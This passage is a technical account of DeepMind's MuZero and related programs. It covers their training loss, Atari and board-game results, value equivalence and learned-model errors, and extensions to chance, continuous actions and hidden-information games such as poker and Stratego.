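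For Atari games, Schrittwieser and colleagues used a discount of 0.997, so a reward 100 actions away counts 74 percent as much as an immediate one. For board games the discount is 1 and the only reward is the final result, so the sum contains only the value, as in AlphaZero.

Video game scores also vary widely in size. An average in the thousands would make the exploration term in the selection rule negligible, so the program rescales the averages to make the lowest value in the tree 0 and the highest 1. If the values in the tree run from 2 to 6, the estimate of 3.33 becomes 0.33.

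MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games. During training it then picks an action at random, favoring those with more visits, as AlphaZero does, but in Atari games these choices become less random over time. If two actions have 30 and 20 visits, the program picks the one with 30 visits 60 percent of the time in the first half of training, 69 percent in the next quarter and 84 percent in the last. The environment carries out the action and returns a new observation. The next search starts from that observation, so errors in a simulated line do not carry over to the next move.

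### One training step

MuZero stores its games, including the observations, the actions, the rewards and the share of visits each action received. A training step takes a moment t from a stored game, along with the next five actions the program took. It runs h on the observations up to t and then applies g five times, once for each action. The network receives no observations from after t, so its predictions about the later steps depend only on s⁰ and the actions.

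| Step | What the network receives | What its predictions should match |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The observations up to t | The visit shares and the value target at t |
| 1 | The first real action | The reward for that action, and the visit shares and value target at t + 1 |
| 2 to 5 | One more real action each time | The same quantities, one moment later each time |

That makes 17 comparisons: six for the policy, six for the value and five for the reward. The loss adds them up. In the supplement to the journal version, *Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model* (2020), the formula is:

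l = Σₖ₌₀ lᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ) + Σₖ₌₀ lᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + Σₖ₌₁ lʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + c‖θ‖²

Each sum runs up to k = 5. π gives the share of search visits each move received, z is the value target and u is the real reward, and p, v and r are the network's predictions. The last term penalises large parameters, as in AlphaZero. The reward sum starts at 1 because no action comes before step 0. The preprint started all three sums at 0.

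In board games, z is the final result, the value error is AlphaZero's squared difference, and the program leaves out the reward term. An Atari game can last half an hour, so the program calculates z without waiting for the end. It adds the next ten rewards, with the discount, to the value that the search estimated for the position reached after them. This calculation is like the backup above, except that the rewards are real. The value network therefore learns partly from the program's own estimates.

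Suppose the third action earned 1 point and the network predicted 0.2. To correct the error, training adjusts the parameters used in h and in all three applications of g. This trains h to include in s⁰ the information g needs to predict a reward three steps later.

The loss does not require a hidden state to match the board or the screen. No term compares s³ with the real position three moves later, or with the hidden state that h would compute from that position. The network can ignore a moving background that does not affect the game, and it can arrange the remaining information in any way that gives good predictions. The preprint relates this to value equivalence, which a model has if it predicts values and rewards correctly, whether or not it otherwise resembles the environment.

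In an Atari game, h reduces about 1.2 million input numbers to a hidden state of 9,216. MuZero has no function for turning the hidden state back into a picture. It has none for recovering a chess position either, so anyone who wants to see the position three moves into MuZero's search has to play the moves on a board.

### The results of 2019

Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero separately for each game. With both programs running 800 simulations per move, MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and was slightly stronger in Go. Its network had 16 blocks of layers, compared with AlphaZero's 20. The team suggests that hidden states may let MuZero build on computation from earlier in a sequence of moves, whereas AlphaZero's network evaluates each board from scratch.

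The Atari benchmark consists of 57 games, and researchers convert the scores to percentages so that they can combine them:

(program's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

In Ms. Pac-Man, random play scored 307 points, the human tester 6,952 and MuZero 243,401. On a scale where random play is 0 percent and the human tester is 100 percent, MuZero's score is 3,659 percent. The human standard is modest. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes it as the performance of a person after two hours of play.

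| Program | Median | Mean | Frames per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 (model-free) | 1,920.6% | 4,024.9% | 37.5 billion |
| MuZero | 2,041.1% | 4,999.2% | 20 billion |
| LASER (model-free) | 431% | not given | 200 million |
| MuZero Reanalyze | 731.1% | 2,168.9% | 200 million |

These were the best results at the time for both large and small amounts of experience. At 60 frames per second, 20 billion frames are more than ten years of continuous play, and 200 million are about 39 days.

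The median does not reflect MuZero's worst games. It scored below the human tester in six of the 57: Montezuma's Revenge, Venture, Skiing, Solaris, Pitfall! and Private Eye. It got 0 points in Montezuma's Revenge and almost none in Venture, and it did worse than random play in Skiing and Solaris. In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to reach a key, which takes about 70 decisions (Lintunen and Machado, 2026, *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*), and random play scored 0 in this game. A program that never earns a reward has no examples to learn from, and searching further with the same network does not help.

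The percentages can also overstate how well a program plays. In Tennis, MuZero averaged exactly 0, with no variation over 1,000 test games, and this counts as 153 percent because the human tester averaged about −8.

To find out whether search contributed to learning, the team trained a similar network on Ms. Pac-Man with a standard model-free method and no search. This network matched R2D2's score, but it learned more slowly than MuZero and its final score was much lower than MuZero's. The result is evidence that learning from search helps, although it comes from a single game.

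### Searching old games again

MuZero Reanalyze, the version that used 200 million frames, learns more from each stored game. The visit shares in an old game come from a search that used the network at the time, and a later network would often search better. Reanalyze therefore reruns the search on stored observations with the latest parameters.

Suppose an early search gave 20 of its 50 visits to jumping and 30 to running, and Reanalyze repeats the search with the latest network and gives jumping 45. The target for jumping rises from 0.4 to 0.9 without any new play, while the recorded actions and rewards stay the same. If the program chose running in the original game, the recording doesn't show what jumping would have led to, so the new target depends on the learned model predicting that correctly.

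The preprint reports that Reanalyze used such fresh targets in 80 percent of its training updates. *MuZero*, a 2020 blog post by Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues on the journal version, puts the share at 90 percent. Reanalyze also used each stored moment 20 times as often in training, gave the value error a quarter of its previous weight and added up only five real rewards before relying on an estimate. The preprint does not separate the effects of these changes, so the 731 percent figure reflects all of them together.

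### What has overtaken the Atari figures

Later programs have surpassed MuZero's Atari scores. Four months after the MuZero preprint, DeepMind (2020) announced Agent57, a model-free program that scored above the human benchmark even in the hardest games, where MuZero was far below that benchmark. LBC, which came later, reached a mean of more than 10,000 percent, about twice MuZero's, according to *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence*.

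Even these programs do not match the best human players. On SABER, a measure based on human world records, LBC's median is 65 percent and Agent57's is 44 percent. On the scale that uses the human tester, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) calculates the median of the world records as 3,716 percent. MuZero's 2,041 percent was very good for a program but well below that median.

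*Muesli* (Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues, 2021) matched the median score of a more recent version of MuZero without a tree search. It learns a model like MuZero's but uses it only in training, to look one step ahead. When it plays, it takes its actions directly from the policy network.

Dreamer, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, also acts without looking ahead. It trains its policy on sequences that its learned model generates. With 200 million frames, its median is 830 percent, compared with 693 for MuZero. These percentages are not directly comparable with the 731 percent from 2019, because Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues used a setting in which the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the chosen one. In the journal version, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (2025), they add that Dreamer needed only a fraction of MuZero's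 computing resources. Unlike MuZero, Dreamer trains its model to reconstruct the screen, and Hafner and colleagues found that its performance depends mostly on this part of the training.

The hardest games are still difficult for programs with limited experience. In October 2026, Lintunen and Machado compared their own program, Wayfarer, with Dreamer and two model-free programs on ten such games, using 200 million frames for each. Wayfarer and Dreamer did about equally well overall, and Wayfarer's median was 69 percent of the human score. In Pitfall!, none of the four scored above zero. Agent57 had done better in the hardest games, but it learned from many copies of a game at once and from far more experience.

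MuZero's Atari scores are therefore weak evidence that a program needs tree search to play these games well. Its board game results are better evidence for the method, because there it matched AlphaZero, which used the exact rules in its search.

### What "without the rules" means

DeepMind's web page *AlphaZero and MuZero* states that MuZero reached AlphaZero's level "without being told the rules of any game". This is true within the search, except that MuZero is given the legal moves in the current position. To learn chess, it still needs a working implementation of the game.

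During training, ordinary code with the exact rules keeps track of the real board. It supplies the legal moves before each turn, carries out the chosen move, detects the end of the game and reports the winner. In an Atari game, the original game program does the same and also supplies the points. MuZero is in a similar position to someone who learns chess without reading the rules, on a website that rejects illegal moves and reports the result.

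As they had for AlphaZero, the developers also built some knowledge of each game into the format of the inputs and outputs. In chess, the description of a move includes the piece a pawn promotes to. They chose a history of 100 positions because chess has draws that depend on earlier play. This format gives the network more information than a picture of the board would, though it doesn't include how a bishop moves.

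MuZero can search without a simulator. To try a move in its search tree, AlphaZero needs code that can compute the next position from any imagined one. MuZero instead needs an environment that runs forwards, one real action at a time, and never has to undo an action. This saves little work in chess, where the code already exists. It matters when people can observe the result of an action but cannot write a program that predicts it.

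The second of the five reasons for calling a classical engine a tool, that it searches with the exact rules, therefore holds only for the first move of MuZero's line of play. The environment rules out illegal moves there, but the later moves that made the first one look good may include an illegal move or continue past the end of the game.

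## What MuZero's learned model represents and where it fails

An illegal move deep in MuZero's search need not do harm, as long as the search still arrives at the right values. Researchers have since defined this property, called value equivalence, more precisely and measured how closely MuZero's trained models satisfy it.

### Value equivalence

The definition comes from Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. It relies on the Bellman update, a standard calculation in reinforcement learning. The update takes a policy π, which chooses the actions, and a function v, which gives every situation a number. For a situation s, it computes the average reward for the next action, plus the discounted average of v in the situation s′ that follows:

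T v(s) = E[r(s, a) + γ · v(s′)]

E is the average over the policy's choices and the possible results, and γ is the discount. A model is value equivalent to the environment for a chosen set of policies and set of functions if it gives the same update as the environment for every policy and function in those sets.

Suppose a video game has a light in the corner of the screen that flickers at random and has no effect on the score. In one situation, the policy goes left or right with equal probability. Going left earns 1 point and leads to a situation worth 4, while going right earns nothing and leads to a situation worth 6. With a discount of 0.9, left gives 1 + 0.9 · 4 = 4.6, right gives 0.9 · 6 = 5.4, and the update is their average, 5. Leaving the light out of the model doesn't change this result.

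But if the set of functions includes one that is 1 when the light is on and 0 when it is off, a model without the light cannot compute the update for that function. Grimm and colleagues proved that adding policies or functions to the sets can rule out models but never admit new ones, and that if the sets include all policies and functions, only a perfect model of the environment remains.

*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by requiring a model only to give the correct value for each policy, meaning the total future reward expected from following that policy. The light affects no policy's value, so a model can omit it even if the set includes every policy.

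Such a model can misrepresent the environment's dynamics as well as its irrelevant details. In a small grid world called Four Rooms, Grimm and colleagues found a model that often moved the player diagonally, which the real environment does not allow. Its errors balanced out, so every policy still had the correct value. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this kind of model a misspecification suited to the task, because its values stay correct even when it is wrong about what an observer would see.

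Perfect planning in a model like this still finds the best policy if the model gives the correct value for every deterministic policy, meaning one that always takes the same action in the same situation. An environment with only ten situations and four actions has about a million of these. If there is only one optimal policy and the model gets just that policy's value wrong, planning may miss it.

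MuZero's training comes with a much weaker guarantee. Under some simplifying assumptions, Grimm and colleagues showed that a low loss limits the model's error only for the policy MuZero is currently following. Their result therefore gives no reason to expect accurate predictions about behaviour that MuZero has never tried. When they also trained the model on the values of stored earlier policies, MuZero's median Atari score improved slightly.

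### Errors away from familiar play

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured these errors in three environments without randomness: Cart Pole, where the program moves a cart to keep a pole upright; Lunar Lander, where it lands a spacecraft; and the Atari game Breakout, where it bounces a ball to knock out bricks. The researchers trained 30 copies of MuZero on each of the first two and 20 on Breakout. To test a model, they gave it a sequence of actions, added up the rewards it predicted, and compared the total with what the same actions earned in the real environment.

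On action sequences from MuZero's own behaviour, the model's error was close to zero when the sequences were short but grew with their length. The longest sequences had ten actions (five in Breakout), the furthest ahead the model was trained to predict. The models were therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had produced their training data.

The team then tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two environments. The less likely MuZero was to choose a sequence, the larger the error tended to be. The dynamics function learns from stored games, which contain few examples of what unusual actions lead to. KataGo's value network misjudged rings of stones for a similar reason, although KataGo had the correct board.

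Models from early in training also made large errors in evaluating the same program's later, better policies, except in Breakout, where five steps may have been too few to reveal a difference. These errors limit what planning can achieve, because a search cannot identify a better policy if the model assigns it the wrong value.

To see how much this matters, He and colleagues ran the search with an equal prior for every action instead of the policy network's prior. They also replaced the value network's estimates with random continuations inside the model, so the result depended mainly on the model. This search worked to some extent in Cart Pole and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout.

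A made-up example shows how the prior helps. A familiar action is worth 0.6, and the model estimates it correctly. An unfamiliar action is worth 0.2, but the model estimates it at 0.7. With equal priors and c set to 1.25 in the selection rule (ignoring the rescaling of averages), 50 simulations give the unfamiliar action about 32 visits and the familiar one 18. With priors of 0.98 for the familiar action and 0.02 for the unfamiliar one, all 50 visits go to the familiar action.

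The policy network learns to predict the search's choices, so actions with a high prior are mostly those that MuZero has often taken and the model has often been trained on. He and colleagues confirmed in Cart Pole that the model's errors were smaller along the lines the search explored with the prior than along those it explored without it. The prior mainly saves time in AlphaZero, but in MuZero it also keeps the search where the model is reliable.

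This protection weakens in a long search. In the example, the search first visits the unfamiliar action after about 670 simulations. Because the action's value is inflated, every further simulation then visits it, and by about 1,350 simulations it has the most visits.

The value network, like the dynamics function, must be unreliable after unlikely actions, because search can fail even with an exact simulator. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) replaced the learned model in trained MuZero programs with an exact simulator, but made the programs search breadth-first, trying every action whatever its prior, and performance collapsed. In Sokoban, trying each of the five actions once and taking the one with the highest value was much worse than following the policy network with no search.

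### Decoding the hidden states

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) added a decoder that turns MuZero's hidden states back into pictures, to see what the states contain. They trained small versions of MuZero on 9-by-9 Go, Gomoku (in which five stones in a row win), Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man and Pong. The decoder had no consistent effect on playing strength. But the team trained it together with the rest of the network, which encouraged the hidden states to keep information about the picture, so those of an ordinary MuZero may keep less.

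In the board games, the decoded positions were clear after a few simulated moves and blurred after 20. The Atari pictures deteriorated sooner, especially small moving objects such as the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man. In Breakout, the decoder could not show the ball even when the hidden state came directly from the real screen. The hidden state may still have encoded the ball, since a ball covers so few pixels that leaving it out hardly raises the decoder's error.

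Some of the difference between the games appeared only over long sequences. The decoded pictures followed actual play in all five games when the model predicted five steps ahead, as it had in training. When it predicted everything from the starting position, they still followed play in Go and Gomoku, with some mistakes, but not in the Atari games.

The team also decoded a search tree from Gomoku. In one line, the search placed a stone on an occupied point, and the decoded board became blurry. In another, Black had already won, but the search continued until White also had five in a row. The value still correctly favoured Black.

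To test this more widely, Guei and colleagues ran the model for 100 moves past the end of 500 finished games. Its values stayed accurate for about the first ten moves, although training had covered only five steps at a time. MuZero cannot detect the end of a game inside its tree, and long searches near the end of a game contain many positions past it. Accurate values in those positions make this less of a problem.

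Guei and colleagues argue that MuZero plays well despite an inaccurate model because the search averages many values. In Go, some predictions were too high and others too low, so an average over 15 or 30 steps was much more accurate than a single prediction. In Pong, averaging made no significant difference, apparently because the errors all went in the same direction. The argument is plausible for familiar lines of play, but the team measured the averages over the course of games, whereas He and colleagues found the largest errors after actions that MuZero would rarely choose.

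### Longer searches

If the learned model were as good as the real rules, giving MuZero more time should help it as much as it helps AlphaZero. Schrittwieser and colleagues tested this in Go with up to ten seconds per move, about 100 times as long as the searches used in training. MuZero kept improving and matched AlphaZero throughout. In Atari games, the gains were much smaller and stopped at around 100 simulations. Later studies found a similar split:

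| Study | Environment | Effect of more simulations on a trained program |
|---|---|---|
| Schrittwieser and colleagues | Go | Improves up to 10 seconds per move |
| Schrittwieser and colleagues | 57 Atari games | Improves up to about 100 simulations, then declines slightly |
| Guei and colleagues | 9-by-9 Go, Gomoku | Improves |
| Guei and colleagues | Pong | No change |
| Guei and colleagues | Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man | Declines after thousands of simulations |
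| Hamrick and colleagues | Acrobot, Sokoban | Improves slightly |
| Hamrick and colleagues | Minipacman | Declines |

Acrobot is a control task in which the program swings up a jointed arm, and Minipacman is a simplified Ms. Pac-Man with changeable mazes. In Pong, the program already got the best possible score, so a longer search could not improve it. The declines fit the account of the prior given above, because a long search eventually reaches actions that the model overrates. Errors that build up over very long sequences of actions could also cause the declines, and the tests do not distinguish between these explanations.

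Minipacman provides the clearest evidence that the model is partly responsible. Hamrick and colleagues trained MuZero on up to 100 mazes and tested it on new ones. With the learned model, its score rose very slightly up to 125 simulations and then dropped sharply. With an exact simulator, its score did not start to drop until 3,125 simulations. Even with the simulator, MuZero scored well below what it could have reached by training on the new mazes.

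### Planning or a training aid

MuZero may play well because its model is accurate enough for it to plan by looking ahead. Another explanation, which He and colleagues favour, is that learning the model mainly gives the network a better way to represent values and policies.

Hamrick and colleagues measured what search contributes by removing it from different stages. Their eight tasks were Ms. Pac-Man, Minipacman, the Atari game Hero, Sokoban, 9-by-9 Go and three control tasks. On their scale, an untrained network scores 0 percent and the full MuZero scores 100.

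| Where the program used the full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere; it looked one step ahead to compute training targets | 46.7% |
| Computing training targets | 68.5% |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, and choosing actions in the final test | 100% |

More than four fifths of the gain from search came during training. Search gives the policy network better targets and takes the program into situations that a weaker player would not reach. By the final test, the network had absorbed most of the benefit. That figure is a median, however, and search during the test was crucial in Go and Acrobot.

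Training did not require deep searches. In most tasks, limiting the tree to two steps made little difference, and even in Go and Sokoban the program still learned reasonably well. Schrittwieser and colleagues had also found that MuZero could learn Ms. Pac-Man with only six simulations per move, fewer than the game's eight actions.

Danihelka and colleagues later developed a version called Gumbel MuZero. According to He and colleagues, its improved planning made it strong in Go with only two or four simulations per move. The original method is badly suited to such short searches because it trains the policy on each move's share of the visits, which can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent with two simulations. Two simulations cannot look far ahead, so most of Gumbel MuZero's strength at that setting must come from its network.

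These results favour the second explanation for most video games. The first has better support in Go, where MuZero gained as much from extra search time as a program with the exact rules did. This does not show that its model is accurate everywhere, because the prior kept those searches mostly on sensible moves.

The two explanations also overlap. Search can produce good training targets only if the model is reasonably good at predicting the results of alternatives close to the current policy, and He and colleagues found the model most accurate for those alternatives. MuZero seems to plan well near its current policy, and it improves through many small changes to that policy.

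The difference between games matters to anyone who wants to understand or control MuZero. In Go, the search tree contains much of the reason for a move, even if some of its positions are impossible. In many Atari games, the policy network plays well without search, so inspecting the tree explains less and limiting the number of simulations weakens the program only slightly.

### Results from theory

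Proofs about MuZero's method exist only for much simpler problems. In *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026), Tian, Zhang and colleagues studied a standard problem from control theory, in which a controller steers a system that changes linearly, with random disturbances, and receives only noisy measurements of it. The cost depends on the squares of the system's state and the control signals.

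They proved that a method resembling MuZero's can solve this problem. The method learns its hidden states and dynamics only by predicting costs, without reconstructing the measurements. One long recording of the system is enough to find a nearly optimal controller, and doubling the length of the recording roughly halves the remaining gap from the optimum.

The analysis also revealed a possible fault when training checks only one step ahead. In this setting, the predicted cost depends only on the length of the hidden state, so (3, 4) and (5, 0) both give 25 (3² + 4² = 5²). The dynamics function may therefore produce (5, 0) for a situation that the representation function would encode as (3, 4). The first prediction is correct, but the next one starts from the wrong hidden state. MuZero avoids this by training on several steps in a row. Tian and colleagues instead added a calculation that aligns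 the two functions.

*Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain continuity assumptions, a deterministic model like MuZero's can predict the correct average value one step ahead even when the environment involves chance. The proof shows that such a model exists, but training may not find it.

Making the model random creates a different problem. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the next value is +1 or −1. A model that always predicts the average, 0, has a squared error of 1. A model that correctly predicts +1 half the time and −1 half the time has an error of 0 when it matches the coin and 4 when it does not, for an average of 2. MuZero's loss is therefore lower for the model that leaves out the randomness. Voelcker and colleagues propose subtracting the variance of the model's predictions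 from the loss. That variance is 1 in this example, so subtracting it removes the penalty. In tests with simulated robots, the correction clearly helped a humanoid but made less difference for a dog.

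## Chance, continuous actions and hidden information

The original MuZero relies on three assumptions. Its dynamics function gives a single result for each action, its search needs a list of every available action, and its observations have to contain everything that matters. Backgammon breaks the first assumption, a robot's joints break the second and poker breaks the third. Later programs dropped the assumptions separately:

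| Assumption | Programs that drop it | Rules inside the search |
|---|---|---|
| An action always has the same result | Stochastic MuZero | Learned |
| The program can list every action | Sampled MuZero, EfficientZero V2 | Learned |
| Nothing relevant is hidden | ReBeL, Student of Games, Ataraxos | Exact |

### Chance

In the puzzle game 2048, the player slides all the numbered tiles on a 4-by-4 grid in one direction. Two equal tiles that meet merge into one with twice the number, and the player earns points equal to the merged tile's number. The game then adds a tile to a random empty cell (Guei, 2022, *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048*). The added tile is a 2 with 90 percent probability and a 4 otherwise.

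Suppose that a slide leaves two empty cells, and that the player's future points depend on where the new tile lands (the numbers are invented, and the example ignores whether the tile is a 2 or a 4):

| New tile | Points if the next slide is up | Points if the next slide is left |
|---|---|---|
| In the first cell | 100 | 0 |
| In the second cell | 0 | 100 |

The player sees the new tile before choosing, so the first slide is worth 100 points. MuZero's model has to represent both outcomes with the same hidden state. If its training games contain both replies equally often after each outcome, its best prediction for either reply is the average, 50. A search with this model would wrongly prefer a different first slide worth 70.

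Stochastic MuZero divides each step into two parts. Schrittwieser (2022), in *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model*, a blog post about the paper of the same name, calls the situation between them an afterstate. In 2048, this is the board after the slide but before the new tile appears. In backgammon, it is the board after one player's move but before the other rolls the dice. The network keeps MuZero's representation and prediction functions but has three functions in place of its dynamics function:

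- afterstate dynamics: y = φ(s, a)
- afterstate prediction: (value of y, probability of each chance outcome) = ψ(y)
- dynamics: (r, s′) = g(y, c), where c is a chance outcome

At a hidden state, the search picks an action by the usual selection rule. At an afterstate, it samples an outcome from the probabilities given by ψ. In the example, about half the simulations go through each outcome. The search keeps separate visit counts and averages for the replies to each outcome, so it can find that sliding up is the better move after one and sliding left is better after the other.

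The program learns the possible chance outcomes without being given them by its developers. During training, another network receives the observation that followed and assigns it one of a fixed set of codes, and ψ learns to predict these codes. Schrittwieser reports that the model used 21 codes in backgammon, the number of different rolls of two dice (15 with unequal numbers and six doubles). It used only one in Go, where nothing is random. People can therefore check this part of the learned model against the real rules, although they cannot read the model's hidden states.

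In backgammon, Stochastic MuZero beat the Grandmaster setting of GNU Backgammon, which searches three moves ahead. With about 20 legal moves per turn and 21 possible rolls between turns, a search of that depth comes to about 3.5 million positions (20 × 21 × 20 × 21 × 20), far more than Stochastic MuZero examined. Stochastic MuZero also matched the original MuZero in Go.

The results in 2048 are less clear. Schrittwieser reports that Stochastic MuZero strongly outperformed MuZero and also beat the best earlier programs, which used the exact rules. Guei describes Stochastic MuZero's results as comparable to those of other strong programs, with an average score of about 510,000 points. Guei's program, which searches with the exact rules and the known probabilities of new tiles, averages 625,377, so a learned model of chance does not hold the record in this game.

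*LightZero* (2023), a benchmark of MuZero and its relatives, found that Stochastic MuZero did only marginally better than MuZero in the game 2048, and that it had difficulty when the game had more possible chance outcomes. The larger advantage DeepMind reported for Stochastic MuZero may depend on much longer training.

### Continuous actions

MuZero's policy network gives a probability to every action, which is impossible if an action is a precise force or angle. Rounding forces and angles to a few settings does not help much. A simulated humanoid with 21 controls and three settings for each would have 3²¹, or about 10 billion, possible actions.

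*Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2021) introduced Sampled MuZero, which draws a small number of actions at random and searches only those. It normally draws them from its own policy, so likely actions appear more often, and the search has to account for this when it assigns priors.

Suppose that a policy for steering a car makes each gentle turn twice as likely as each sharp turn, and that the two ranges are equally wide. Of 21 actions drawn from this policy, about 14 will be gentle and seven sharp. The sample already reflects the policy's preference. If the search also gave each gentle turn twice the prior of a sharp one, gentle turns would have 28 / 35, or 80 percent, of the total instead of 67 percent. Sampled MuZero corrects for this with the formula

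prior ∝ (β̂ / β) · π

Here π is the policy's probability for an action, β is the probability of drawing it, and β̂ is its share of the actual draws. When the program draws from the policy itself, β equals π and the two cancel, so every draw has the same prior. Hubert and colleagues proved that, as the sample grows, the result approaches that of a search over all actions. They also found the program was much less robust without the correction.

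In Go, a program that considered 50 sampled moves at each position played nearly as well as one that considered all 362. In Ms. Pac-Man, three sampled actions were nearly enough to match a program that considered every action, but two were not. The program also learned to control simulated bodies, including a humanoid with 21 controls that it learned to move from images alone. On several tasks with another humanoid, which had 56 controls, it beat the published results with less than a tenth of the experience, though the researchers trained it only once per task.

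A benchmark with delays, noise and missing measurements was harder. Its scores run up to about 1,000. At the easiest level, Sampled MuZero scored 289 on the humanoid task, while the best of three other methods scored 103. At the hardest level, all four methods scored less than 2 on the humanoid task, and Sampled MuZero clearly led on only one of the four tasks.

### Learning from little experience

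Collecting experience on a real robot is slow, so researchers also tried to make MuZero learn from less of it. *Agents Explore the Environment Beyond Good Actions to Improve Their Model* (2023) lists three changes that EfficientZero, a 2021 program, made to MuZero. EfficientZero trains the hidden state predicted after an action to resemble the one computed from the next real observation, which MuZero's loss does not do. It predicts the total reward over several steps, so it doesn't have to predict exactly when each reward arrives. It also adjusts the value targets from old games, because the program would now play them differently.

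Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EfficientZero V2*, extended this program to continuous actions. They tested it on 26 Atari games with about two hours of play in each. The scores use the same scale as MuZero's earlier Atari results:

| Program | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 56.2% | 22.7% |
| Dreamer | 112.0% | 49.0% |
| EfficientZero | 194.5% | 109.0% |
| BBF (model-free) | 224.7% | 91.7% |
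| EfficientZero V2 | 242.8% | 128.6% |

EfficientZero V2 beat the human tester in 15 of the 26 games. It scored more than seven times the human level in Asterix but got no points in Freeway, where MuZero had scored 21.8.

For control tasks, EfficientZero V2 draws some actions from its policy and others from a flattened version of that policy, so that the search also tries actions to which the policy gives low probability. In 20 tasks with images as input, its mean score was 726, compared with 499 for Dreamer. With measurements such as joint angles as input, it scored 723, slightly below TD-MPC2's 741. TD-MPC2 predicts 9,216 hidden states to choose an action, whereas EfficientZero V2 predicts 32. EfficientZero V2's advantage over other programs shrinks when all of them have more experience.

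The program also uses its learned model to recalculate the value of old situations. An inaccurate model would make these values worse, so early in training, and for recent games, the program instead uses real rewards followed by a value estimate.

### Why a position may have no single value

Cards that a player cannot see differ from dice rolls because an opponent responds to the player's strategy, and in games with hidden information this affects what a position is worth. Schrittwieser suggests that Stochastic MuZero can handle unseen cards as a kind of chance, and *Vector Quantized Models for Planning* (2021), which describes an earlier program with learned outcomes, even treated a chess opponent as part of the environment.

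In rock-paper-scissors, suppose one player chooses first and keeps the choice secret. If the opponent chooses each option a third of the time, rock, paper and scissors are all worth 0. A search that compares these values could therefore play rock every time. But an opponent who discovers this habit will always play paper, and rock is then worth −1. The value of rock depends on how often the player would have chosen paper or scissors instead.

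A small poker game shows the same problem for a position in the middle of play. Ann and Ben have each put one chip into the pot. Ann has an ace or a queen with equal probability, and both players know that Ben has a king. Ann may bet two chips, which Ben must match to see her card. If he folds, she takes the pot. If she does not bet, the higher card wins.

Ann always bets with an ace. When she bets, Ben sees exactly the same thing whatever her card is. If he calls, he loses two chips to an ace and gains four against a queen. The value of calling therefore depends on how often Ann bluffs:

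| Share of queens with which Ann bets | Probability that she has a queen after a bet | Value of calling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −2 |
| Half | 1/3 | 0 |
| All | 1/2 | +1 |

Folding is worth 0 to Ben, so he should fold if Ann never bluffs and call if she always does. Ann wins an average of one chip from the pot in either case if Ben makes his best reply. If she bluffs with half her queens, she wins an average of 1.5 chips whatever Ben does.

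If Ben also calls half the time, neither player can gain by changing strategy while the other doesn't. Such a pair of strategies is called a Nash equilibrium. A program that learns to play it will bluff at the right rate without any code written specifically for bluffing.

A model trained on games in which Ann bluffed with half her queens would correctly learn that one bet in three comes from a queen. That estimate would be wrong as soon as she changed her strategy, even though the rules and the cards stayed the same.

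### Search over beliefs

ReBeL, a program from Facebook's AI researchers, restores a definite value by adding the players' beliefs to the position. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020) call the result a public belief state in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*. It consists of the probabilities that an observer who knew both players' strategies would give to the hidden information after seeing all the public events. After Ann's bet, the state might include "ace 2/3, queen 1/3". If she bluffed with every queen, it would include "ace 1/2, queen 1/2", a different state that can have a different value.

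ReBeL's value network takes these probabilities as input. The search starts with strategies for both players, works out the beliefs that would follow from them, and uses the network to evaluate the positions where the search stops. It then adjusts the strategies and repeats the process. AlphaZero's search follows individual positions, and Brown and colleagues note that such methods have no sound theoretical basis when information is hidden. The poker program DeepStack had already used a value function over beliefs, but ReBeL trained its own through self-play with search.

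DeepMind's Student of Games, which Schmid and colleagues published in 2023, applied search over beliefs to chess and Go as well as poker and the board game Scotland Yard. Its search tree grows gradually, as AlphaZero's does, but the program repeatedly revises both players' strategies within the tree. Chess and Go have no hidden information, so the belief reduces to a single position. The program played both well but was weaker than AlphaZero.

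ReBeL and Student of Games use the exact rules to compute the result of each action. The programs also need the rules to determine which cards or hidden locations are possible before assigning probabilities to them.

These probabilities become too numerous to manage when much is hidden. In Texas hold'em, a player has one of 1,326 possible hands, so a complete belief about two players' hands needs only 2,652 numbers. But in Stratego, the pieces can be arranged in more than 10³³ ways.

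### Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a 10-by-10 board and tries to capture the opponent's flag. Each player can see where the opponent's pieces are but not what they are. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both are revealed and at least one leaves the board, usually the lower-ranked one.

DeepMind's earlier program, DeepNash, learned to play Stratego without search. Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, judged existing search methods impractical because the game has so many possible hidden arrangements. They trained DeepNash through self-play to approximate a Nash equilibrium. DeepMind (2022) described the program as going "far beyond game tree search altogether".

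Ataraxos, a later program from four American universities, brought search back. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) used self-play to train one network to arrange the pieces and another to choose moves and estimate the outcome (*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*). In games like this, simple self-play can cycle between strategies, as when a program that always plays rock learns to switch to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. The team reduced this problem by penalising strategies that moved too far from random play. They began training with a strong penalty and large changes to the strategy, then lowered both together.

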